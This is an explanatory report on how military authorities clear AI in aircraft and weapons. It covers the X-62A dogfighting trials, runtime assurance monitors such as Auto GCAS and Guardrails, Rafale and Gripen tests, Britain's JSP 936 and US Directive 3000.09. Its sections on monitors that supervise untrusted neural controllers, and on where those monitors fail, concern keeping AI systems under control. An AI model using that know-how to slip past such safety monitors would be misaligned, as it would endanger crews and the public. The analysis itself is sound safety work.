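The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, excludes state aircraft, those in military, customs or police service. A fighter therefore needs no type certificate from the FAA or EASA. Each country's military authority sets its own airworthiness requirements and decides whether an aircraft meets them. Britain has a Military Aviation Authority for this, while France's procurement agency, the DGA, both buys aircraft and issues their type certificates. Some aircraft go through both the civil and military systems. EASA certified the basic A400M transport in 2013, and military authorities dealt with functions such as dropping paratroops.

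The US Air Force assesses aircraft against a handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. If engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires an official to formally accept the remaining risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one goes to the service's head of acquisition. Both officials are responsible for getting the aircraft delivered, so they are less independent than a civil regulator. Unlike a civil manufacturer, they can weigh a missed safety target against the importance of the mission.

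In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) found that military aviation lagged behind civil aviation in adapting its rules to machine learning. Civil flights are often routine, but a military aircraft may have to evade attack, identify targets, coordinate with other aircraft in combat and release weapons. These tasks make an operational design domain much harder to define, because an enemy will try to create conditions the aircraft's systems cannot handle, whereas an airline can avoid such conditions.

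The thesis applies EASA's objectives for AI to a camera system that guides a tanker's refuelling boom, and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement to deal with the gaps. Aerial refuelling is a military task, but it suits civil methods fairly well because the receiving aircraft cooperates, its shape is known, and engineers can measure the correct distance and angles. Target identification usually has none of these advantages.

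### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, and the Air Force has used it for experiments for more than 30 years. In the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developers used it to test machine-learning agents for dogfighting, or close-range air combat.

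The agents started in simulation, where they beat human pilots five out of five times. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents first controlled the X-62A in early December 2022.

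The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by September 2023 the team had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Changes on that scale would be extremely slow under the civil rules for modifying certified software. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says its own team could update agents with flight data and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. Defense News reports that the ACE team sometimes loaded new software while the jet was in the air.

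This was possible because the case for safety rested far more on the aircraft's protections than on the agents. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the X-62A confines an experiment. The experimental controller may use only part of the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres that an F-16 can safely fly. If it crosses a limit, a "safety trip" switches it off and restores normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot can also take control at any time, and the gap between the experiment's limits and the aircraft's real ones gives that pilot room to recover.

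Hobbs and colleagues used this arrangement to plan a hypothetical test in which a neural network brings one aircraft into formation with another. They examined how each command could be dangerous if it came when it should not, failed to come when needed, came too early or late, or lasted for the wrong length of time. They also restricted the test to daylight, good weather and a range of heights that rules out hitting the ground. They note that such an analysis covers only part of what an aircraft in service would need.

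### What the dogfights showed

In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored it and switched between agents. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

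That claim is impressive but narrow. It concerns the pilots' switch during the dogfights and does not necessarily cover the earlier flights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. Several trips in one flight could have kept the aircraft safe while showing that the agent was unsafe.

The sample is also small. If each of the 21 flights lasted an hour and had no dangerous failure, the 3/p rule for failure-free testing would exclude only failure rates above one per seven hours. Even that conclusion would hold only if every flight used the same software, and the team kept changing it.

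Officials refused to tell Defense News how often the agents had beaten the human pilot. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely. The results are much better evidence of that than of an agent's reliability in service. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but he did not say how many of those fights took place in the air.

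A Defense Department statement in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) says the team developed ways to train and test agents for compliance with safety rules "in advance of formal verification methods". The rules covered collisions, the aircraft's limits, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. The evidence that the agents obeyed them therefore came from tests rather than proofs like those for ACAS Xu.

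### How runtime assurance works

The X-62A's safety trips are a form of runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the general method, which repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
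3. The monitor checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft safe from that point.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes control.

The third step matters most. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft inside its recoverable region, the set of situations from which the backup still works. This region is smaller than the set of situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

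For example, suppose that an aircraft must stay above a minimum height, the floor, and is sinking at 100 metres per second. Its backup is to pull up, which slows the descent by 40 m/s every second, after a delay of half a second while the controls respond. The height it loses is:

during the delay: 100 × 0.5 = 50 m

while levelling out: 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 m

The monitor must act at least 175 metres above the floor. If the aircraft sinks twice as fast, it loses four times as much height while levelling out, and the minimum rises to 600 metres.

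This check needs only the aircraft's height, its sink rate and a line of arithmetic, so engineers can write requirements for it and verify it by ordinary methods, regardless of how the network chose its command. Developers can also retrain the network without verifying the monitor again, which would help with the frequent updates that Thales wants.

The check works only if its figures are accurate. If the aircraft is carrying heavy bombs and can slow its descent by only 30 m/s every second, levelling out takes 167 metres instead of 125. A monitor that acts at 175 metres would then let the aircraft sink about 42 metres below the floor. The engineers must either use pessimistic figures throughout, which restricts the network more often than necessary, or give the monitor reliable information about the aircraft's weight.

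### A monitor already in service

Since 2014, F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises a human pilot. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a terrain map, and takes over when that path is about to meet the ground. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), about the same as in the example above.

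In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 270 metres per second. By the same arithmetic, recovering from a descent at that rate takes about 1,100 metres of altitude. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which helps explain the order. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

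Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller would do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for hackers. Even with a monitor, they think engineers need some confidence in the main controller. An agent that triggers the backup every minute will not complete a mission, even if it never crashes.

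Monitors can also conflict with each other. An aircraft heading for both the ground and a forbidden zone may have to enter the zone to avoid the ground. One experimental design deals with the most dangerous violation first, as a pilot would. An integrated monitor could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build.

### Testing a gentler monitor on the X-62A

A sudden switch to the backup wastes performance if the aircraft has to fly close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor, Guardrails, that takes over gradually. It blends two commands:

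command to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1. The computer finds the margin by simulating the backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn, from the aircraft's current position and taking the smallest distance from a limit along the way.

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. In one test it had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others it had to enforce a boundary on the map, a limit of 4 g, or several limits together, while the pilot tried to break them. The aircraft stayed within the height limits and the boundary. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the simplified model assumed. It also bounced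 gently when the pilot kept pushing against a height limit.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and describe the safety as formally guaranteed. But the guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, and the g overshoots show that the difference between the model and the real aircraft can matter. Singletary also runs a company that is turning this kind of monitor into a product.

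All 14 scenarios had a human at the controls. A pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network could do things no pilot would try, such as reversing a command many times a second. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ED-324 excludes. After some tuning, the monitor kept the network within the limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

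### Later flights with real sensors

*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI controlled it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. The flight showed that he trusted the whole arrangement, including the safety pilot on board, but it added little evidence about the AI agent itself.

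The conditions remained artificial. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents or contested environments. In flights reported in August 2026, the Air Force gave the agents a real sensor, an infrared search-and-track pod that finds other aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agent steered into position against a T-38 training jet.

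This is significant progress because errors in the sensor data can now affect how the aircraft flies. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, adds that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits its users set. However, the intercepts tested whether the agent could reach a target, not whether it could decide what the target was.

The Air Force is also moving beyond a single experimental jet. In July 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported the first tests of F-16s adapted for AI agents under a programme called VENOM. These aircraft have the equipment of an operational F-16, so agents can learn from the sensors they would have in service. More aircraft will make it easier to accumulate flight hours, provided the software stays the same long enough for the hours to count.

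### Rafale and Gripen E

European manufacturers have put AI on current fighters too. Dassault Aviation (2026) announced on 22 September that it had flight-tested two algorithms on a Rafale, one developed in-house and the other with Thales. *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) reports that Dassault wants "controlled and supervised AI" to support the crew, but that the company did not disclose what the algorithms do or how it set up the tests.

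No outsider can judge how much evidence the functions need without knowing what they are. An algorithm that tidies a display might need little, but one that ranks incoming threats could get the crew killed by putting the wrong missile first, even if the crew formally makes every decision.

Dassault, the Rafale's manufacturer, says the algorithms are mature enough to be eligible for future upgrades to the aircraft, but its assessment is not an airworthiness approval. *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale* (2026), in the Greek magazine ΠΤΗΣΗ, reports that the algorithms have no contract or certification yet and are not in operational service. Permission for a test flight allows a particular aircraft to fly under test conditions, and squadrons would need a separate approval to use the algorithms.

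Shephard's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds* groups these flights with those of the F-16 and the Swedish Gripen E. The Gripen tests gave AI a larger role. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing made three flights with an AI agent called Centaur. The pilot handed over control, and Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for combat beyond visual range and signalled when to fire. On the third flight it faced a real Gripen D. The pilot on board could take back control and kept the decision to fire.

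Saab attributes the quick integration partly to the Gripen E's design, which separates flight-critical software from mission software. Like a monitor, this separation helps with clearance because engineers can change the agent without reassessing the evidence for the flight controls. As with the Rafale, Saab announced a successful test but no approval for operational use.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

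DefenseScoop reports that ACE's results contributed to Kendall's decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October.

Military authorities already have ways to approve uncrewed aircraft. MIL-HDBK-516C covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority issued a military type certificate that allows the MQ-9B, a large drone that can carry weapons, to fly over populated areas. But a crew on the ground controls the MQ-9B, so the certificate is a useful precedent for approving the airframe, radio links and conventional software, but a weak one for approving an agent that learned to fly.

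Removing the pilot makes clearance easier in one respect, because a crash no longer kills anyone on board. An authority can reduce the remaining danger to people on the ground and in nearby aircraft by restricting where the drone flies. However, the drone also loses the safety pilot, who was the X-62A's last protection. A remote operator could fill that role only while the radio link works, and an enemy will try to jam it. Kendall doubted that a person could help in time, telling a defence forum that humans who try to intervene in such combat will lose.

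More of the safety case then rests on the monitor and the backup. On the X-62A, switching off the agent is enough because a pilot can take over and land the aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft needs a trusted backup system that can fly it home, or at least bring it down away from people.

### What a monitor cannot check

Singletary and colleagues' monitor requires a model of how the aircraft moves, a function that calculates how far it is from breaking a limit, and a backup manoeuvre. Engineers can supply all three for avoiding the ground. For target identification they often have a backup, which is to hold fire, but they lack the function. To notice that a network has mistaken an ambulance for a tank, the monitor would have to recognise the ambulance, which is the task that the engineers could not specify. Holding fire also isn't always safe, such as when the target is an incoming missile.

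Simple checks can still prevent some wrongful attacks. A monitor can use position data to block a weapon outside an authorised area or when a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. It can also query a target's identification transponder. A correct coded reply is good evidence that the target is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The battery had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. A monitor that checked only the flight of the Patriot's interceptor would have found nothing wrong.

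A second classifier can screen out the first one's false alarms only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a network examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are hostile, and is right 99% of the time about both kinds. It will flag about 10 hostile vehicles and about 10 harmless ones, so half of its alarms will be false. Requiring a second network of the same quality, with independent errors, to confirm each alarm would cut the false alarms to about one per 10,000 vehicles.

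A person can confirm each target, and American weapons policy has its own rules on human judgement over the use of force. But that person may be looking at the same poor image, have only seconds to decide, and have learned to trust a system that is usually right. Evidence of correct targeting therefore has to come mostly from testing the sensor, the network and the operator together, on realistic targets that include decoys and civilians. A military authority could reasonably clear an agent to fly an aircraft because a good monitor is in place, and still refuse to let it choose what to attack.

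## JSP 936: the British Ministry of Defence's rules

British officials deciding how far to trust an AI agent in combat have to follow Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). This internal Ministry of Defence policy binds the ministry's civil servants and all three armed services. It is not law, and it affects suppliers only through their contracts. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

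Version 1.1, dated November 2024, still appears to be in force. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review is now due. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff from the ministry's leaders, also promises to develop the legal and ethical framework for AI. Only Part 1 of the rules has been published. Part 2 contains guidance, including the toolkit for rating risk. It is listed as unavailable to the public in *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards for project teams.

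The compulsory rules allow some flexibility. In a cover note, the ministry describes much of the policy as an aiming point, because many supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams may also adapt a requirement that does not suit a particular kind of AI, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

### What the policy covers

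AGORA, a database of AI policies, holds an unofficial copy of the ministry's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The policy applies, for example, to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, reinforcement learning in command systems and autonomous vehicles, tools that suggest courses of action, and language models used in personnel work. It does not apply to software such as public search engines, predictive text on phones, or ordinary office assistants where little depends on the result. Teams running older AI should follow the policy as far as they can.

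JSP 936 has a far broader scope than the draft aviation standard ED-324. The ministry can cover so much because it mostly tells people what to consider and who must decide. It does not set an error rate or a number of tests for any of the systems covered.

### Who is accountable

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its projects have suitable oversight. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the policy's first year, lists 17 organisations that have done so, from the Royal Navy to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Each organisation's board must send an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. When a system passes from developers to operational use, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand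 and accept the risk.

These officers do not test or certify AI systems. Under paragraph 6 of the policy, the risk owners, who answer for the harm a system might do, judge whether the evidence is adequate. Projects with significant ethical risk should also have an ethics manager and some independent assurance of ethics, but the word "should" makes both optional. The manager may be someone already working on the project's safety or quality, if competent and independent enough.

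### How risk is rated and who approves it

A project team rates each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks, which include physical injury.

| Rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, exceptionally, a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

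Uses that apply force, or that are novel or contentious, get special attention from the ministry's AI policy unit.

The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. This spares senior officials from reviewing dangers that a simple interlock removes. However, if a team is too optimistic about a safeguard, a dangerous system could go to a junior approver. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS, and a British team could do the same by assuming that an operator will always notice a detector's errors.

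The British rating determines who signs off on a system but, unlike an assurance level in aviation, does not specify how much evidence they need. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief by Di Cooke for the American think tank CSIS, recommends that the ministry's Defence AI Centre publish the minimum evidence for each of the five ratings. Until it does, two approvers could demand very different amounts of testing for equally risky systems.

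### What suppliers must document

Ministry teams must have as much confidence in AI they buy as in AI they build. They must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence and, if a model has a safety role, to provide evidence for the safety argument. The origin of all training and test data must be recorded, including data from third parties. A supplier that builds on somebody else's model or software library must give compelling reasons why this does not undermine confidence in the product.

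Every model for real-world use must come with information about the conditions it suits, its assumptions, and its known errors and weaknesses. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners, explains how suppliers can present this information. A model card records a model's purpose, performance and limits. A data card describes the data, and a system card describes the whole system in which the model works.

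The policy is weakest on contracts. It says ministry teams "should" consider securing access to data, algorithms and models for as long as a system is in use, but does not oblige them to. CSIS notes that the ministry's standard contract terms on intellectual property were written for patents and drawings, and do not suit training data or model weights. Without rights to the weights or training data, the ministry may be unable to retrain a model or investigate a failure if the supplier goes bankrupt.

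### Testing, monitoring and retesting

The ministry accepts that tracing requirements down to code often fails for machine learning. When engineers cannot break a requirement down in the usual way, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet its intent. JSP 936 requires less explanation than Thales does. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision, and relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk.

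Developers must keep separate data sets for training, for their own tests, and for verification of the model by a separate team. Where possible, that team should collect its data separately. Tests must cover the operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic rare cases. Engineers must also show that the system behaves safely outside the domain, where an enemy may try to push it.

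When an AI system replaces a person or an older machine, the target may be the performance of whatever it replaces. An AI route planner, for example, should be no more dangerous than the human planner it replaces. This is the closest the ministry comes to a general pass mark, and it is useful because it gives testers something to measure. It is less useful for a new capability, such as coordinating hundreds of drones, which no person has done before.

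Once a system is in service, staff must monitor both its performance and whether conditions still fall within its domain, but the policy lets them decide how often. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until somebody at the appropriate level has reviewed it. After retraining, engineers must test old abilities as well as new ones, because a network that learns to recognise a new type of boat can get worse at recognising the old ones. Moving to different hardware also requires an analysis of the differences, because even small ones can matter. In the helicopter weight estimator, one compiler setting was enough to change the output.

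CSIS proposes a faster route for routine retraining within the same domain, with full requalification only for larger changes, such as a new model structure. That would help with the overnight updates that Thales considers infeasible under its full process. But whether an update counts as routine would have to depend on the retest results as well as on what the developer meant to change.

### The link to Defence Standard 00-056

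Defence Standard 00-056, the ministry's standard for managing safety, already allowed for evidence that fits no checklist. It dates from the 1990s and requires a safety case. Since 2004 it has mostly set goals and let the contractor choose how to show that a system meets them. Its companion, Defence Standard 00-055, covers software, now including machine learning.

Under JSP 936, engineers must analyse the risks particular to AI and include them in the system's wider safety case. Where appropriate, they must also show that they comply with both standards. An AI component therefore does not need a separate approval system, and its evidence goes to the people who already judge whether the ship or vehicle is safe. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), an American proposal, also calls for organising evidence around explicit claims and updating it throughout a system's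 life.

Researchers on ExamAI, a project on auditing AI, talked with people in the field about using safety cases for certification. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), they report that it was hard to find objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict.

### An illustrative safety case for a naval detector

The following example and its figures are invented. A patrol ship has cameras and a neural network that warns the bridge about small boats on a collision course. The ship keeps its radar and human lookouts.

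The top claim is that, for every type of small boat in the patrol area, the ship is no more likely to hit one when it uses the detector than when it relies on lookouts and radar alone.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team knows how the detector could contribute to a collision | A hazard analysis covering missed boats, late warnings, false alarms and deliberate deception |
| The detector misses fewer than 1% of boats, in daylight and moderate seas | 1,000 separate encounters at sea, recorded by an independent team, with 4 misses |
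| It warns the crew when it cannot see properly | Trials with fog, darkness and salt on the lens |
| Crews respond to warnings and keep a proper lookout | Simulator trials with real crews, in which the detector sometimes fails silently |
| It stays safe after updates | Monthly performance checks, retests of every new version, and a named officer who can switch it off |

The 1% claim seems sound, because with 4 misses in 1,000 encounters, the tester can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 0.9%. The encounters have to be separate, because a camera that films one boat for a minute produces hundreds of images but only one encounter.

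Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 boats were low wooden fishing boats, which show up poorly on radar, and that 3 of the 4 misses were among them. Lookouts working alone used to miss 5% of these boats. After months of reliable warnings, they relax and miss half of the boats that the detector does not report. The chance that nobody sees a wooden boat in time is then:

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%

The risk for these boats has tripled, even though the detector passed its test. If this doubt is correct, the top claim fails, however good the other evidence is. The claim holds only if the detector misses no more than 10% of wooden boats, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. After fixing the detector, the team could show this with about 30 new encounters and no misses. A good assessor would ask for those encounters and check in the crew trials whether "half" was a fair estimate.

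### Is this certification?

JSP 936 does not amount to certification, because no independent body has to approve the product. The ministry writes the requirements, buys the system, uses it and accepts the remaining risk. It is separate from the suppliers whose AI it judges, but it is also their customer and wants the product soon. For AI that it develops itself, the ministry is both developer and judge.

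There are good reasons for this arrangement. A test of a submarine's sonar classifier would reveal which vessels it can and cannot recognise, so few outsiders could safely see the results. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with officials and suppliers, found that secrecy makes it difficult even to explain requirements to outside firms. One interviewee thought that intelligence and security organisations, which do most of this work in-house, generally do it well. Service personnel also know how an enemy might disguise a vehicle or jam a sensor, which a civilian auditor might not think to test for.

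In their letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence's leaders argued that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage. According to CSIS, the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI since April 2026. Contracts above £20 million previously took an average of six and a half years. An outside certifier that needed a year for each system would cancel out some of that gain.

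The argument against starts with a failure of the older system. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe. BAE Systems had written the safety case, the ministry's project team had accepted it, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had failed to challenge it properly, so having an outside firm in the process was not enough.

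The ministry responded in 2010 by creating the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator within defence but separate from the teams that buy and fly aircraft. This is a good precedent for AI because it deals with the conflict of interest without giving secrets to outsiders. JSP 936 creates no equivalent regulator for AI. Existing safety regulators can examine AI as part of an aircraft or a ship, but a targeting tool on an office computer is not part of a vehicle they regulate.

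The ministry is also short of people who can judge the evidence. Its 2025 report identifies the shortage of qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge across all the senior officers' statements. A risk owner who cannot tell a good test from a bad one will depend on the supplier's opinion, so the customer's independence from the developer will provide little protection.

### What is known about the policy in use

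Little evidence has been published, and most of it comes from the ministry or from interviews. The Ministry of Defence describes its own implementation of responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". Its report describes new training, governance groups and useful outside challenge, but gives no example of a named system that the policy stopped or changed. Karner and colleagues' interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in defence testing generally, but called defence's AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues regard assurance as standing still and thinking, and value it less than delivery.

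In December 2023, before JSP 936 existed, a House of Lords committee concluded that the ministry's practice did not live up to its promise of "ambitious, safe and responsible" AI. In 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee found that AI expertise had little influence on procurement decisions, CSIS reports. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow. They reviewed the policy's requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate.

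Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information reply that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Under paragraph 40 of JSP 936, documents made with AI must state this clearly. Low-risk office use is exempt, so the reply does not prove a breach, but without central records the ministry would struggle to show that its staff comply.

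Critics want firmer rules. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more transparency in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. The rules already require much testing, but nobody outside the project can check that it happened and was good enough.

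The Ministry of Defence (2025) announced the AI Model Arena, which evaluates suppliers' models on tests set by the ministry, and aimed to open it in March 2026. CSIS describes it as a working pilot that tests models in realistic missions and under attack, but says it lacks permanent funding and a defined way to use its results in later monitoring. Common tests would at least let the ministry compare suppliers' claims with its own results.

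### The roadmap for third-party assurance

Civilian policy has moved towards outside assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) aims to build a market of firms that check other companies' AI. The department counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market.

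The department considered certifying the people who do the checking, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. Accreditation means that a national body, usually UKAS in Britain, confirms that a firm is competent to carry out particular assessments. The department preferred to start with people, through a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills. It thought the other two options were premature because AI assurance lacks settled technical standards for assessing methods or firms.

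This order is sensible, but it postpones the hardest part, because none of the three options would certify the patrol ship's detector itself. A certified professional might be well qualified to test the detector and still have no agreed figure for how many boats it is allowed to miss.

Since then, the government has funded the groundwork. CSIS lists an £11 million innovation fund, due to open in spring 2026, and a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. The Ministry of Defence also plans to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate any supplier's model quickly.

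CSIS proposes that defence accept civilian certificates for assessors once they exist, and add its own requirements for secrecy, military law and hostile conditions. The ministry already requires a civilian cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials, for many contracts. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees described a more complete division of work, in which the government sets the thresholds, outside firms test against them, and the government then validates the system. The ministry would still make the final decision, but because it would have committed to a pass mark before seeing the results, a hurried project team would find it harder to lower the mark afterwards.

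## Directive 3000.09: American rules and tests for military AI

British policy covers almost every use of AI in defence, whereas the main American rule covers only weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out how the armed services must test weapons that choose or track their own targets, and who must approve them. Like JSP 936, it is policy, not law. The department first issued it in November 2012, and the latest published text dates from January 2023.

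### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that homes in on a formation its operator selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous.

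The table applies the rules to some invented examples.

| Example | Does the directive apply? | Do senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank that the operator chose | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, while an operator supervises | Yes | No, because it defends people against sudden attack |
| Jammer that picks enemy drones and disables them without physical force | Yes | No, because it is non-lethal and aimed at equipment |
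| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Yes | Yes |
| Unarmed drone boat | No | No |
| Software that attacks computer networks | No | No |

The exemption for defensive guns and missiles makes sense because no crew can approve each shot when fifty missiles arrive together. It applies only if an operator supervises the weapon and the targets are equipment, and the weapon must still be tested. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to an AI agent flying the X-62A without weapons.

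The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to several news reports. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without approving each shot.

### Tests and approvals

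Engineers must verify the hardware and software of every weapon the directive covers. Testers then put each weapon through realistic trials, first during development and later in operational conditions. The trials must allow for an enemy who adapts, for example by jamming the weapon or setting out decoys. Testers must also look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input.

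The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and confusion between operator and machine. This addresses Thales's complaint that ordinary failure rates are calculated on the assumption that dangerous inputs occur by accident.

The directive requires new tests for changes made after the first operational trials, to show that critical safety features still work. It treats a weapon as a set of operating states, which might be patrolling, tracking and attacking, with rules for moving between them. A new state needs its own tests, and new rules for moving between states may require a retest of the whole weapon. This approach suits hand-written software, but retraining a target recogniser could make the weapon move from tracking to attacking when it detects a different kind of vehicle, without changing the states or the rules. The general duty to retest covers that case, but testers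 have to decide how much testing is enough.

The Pentagon also expects the weapon to change, so testers must show before it is fielded that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. Civil certification applies to a fixed design and has no such requirement.

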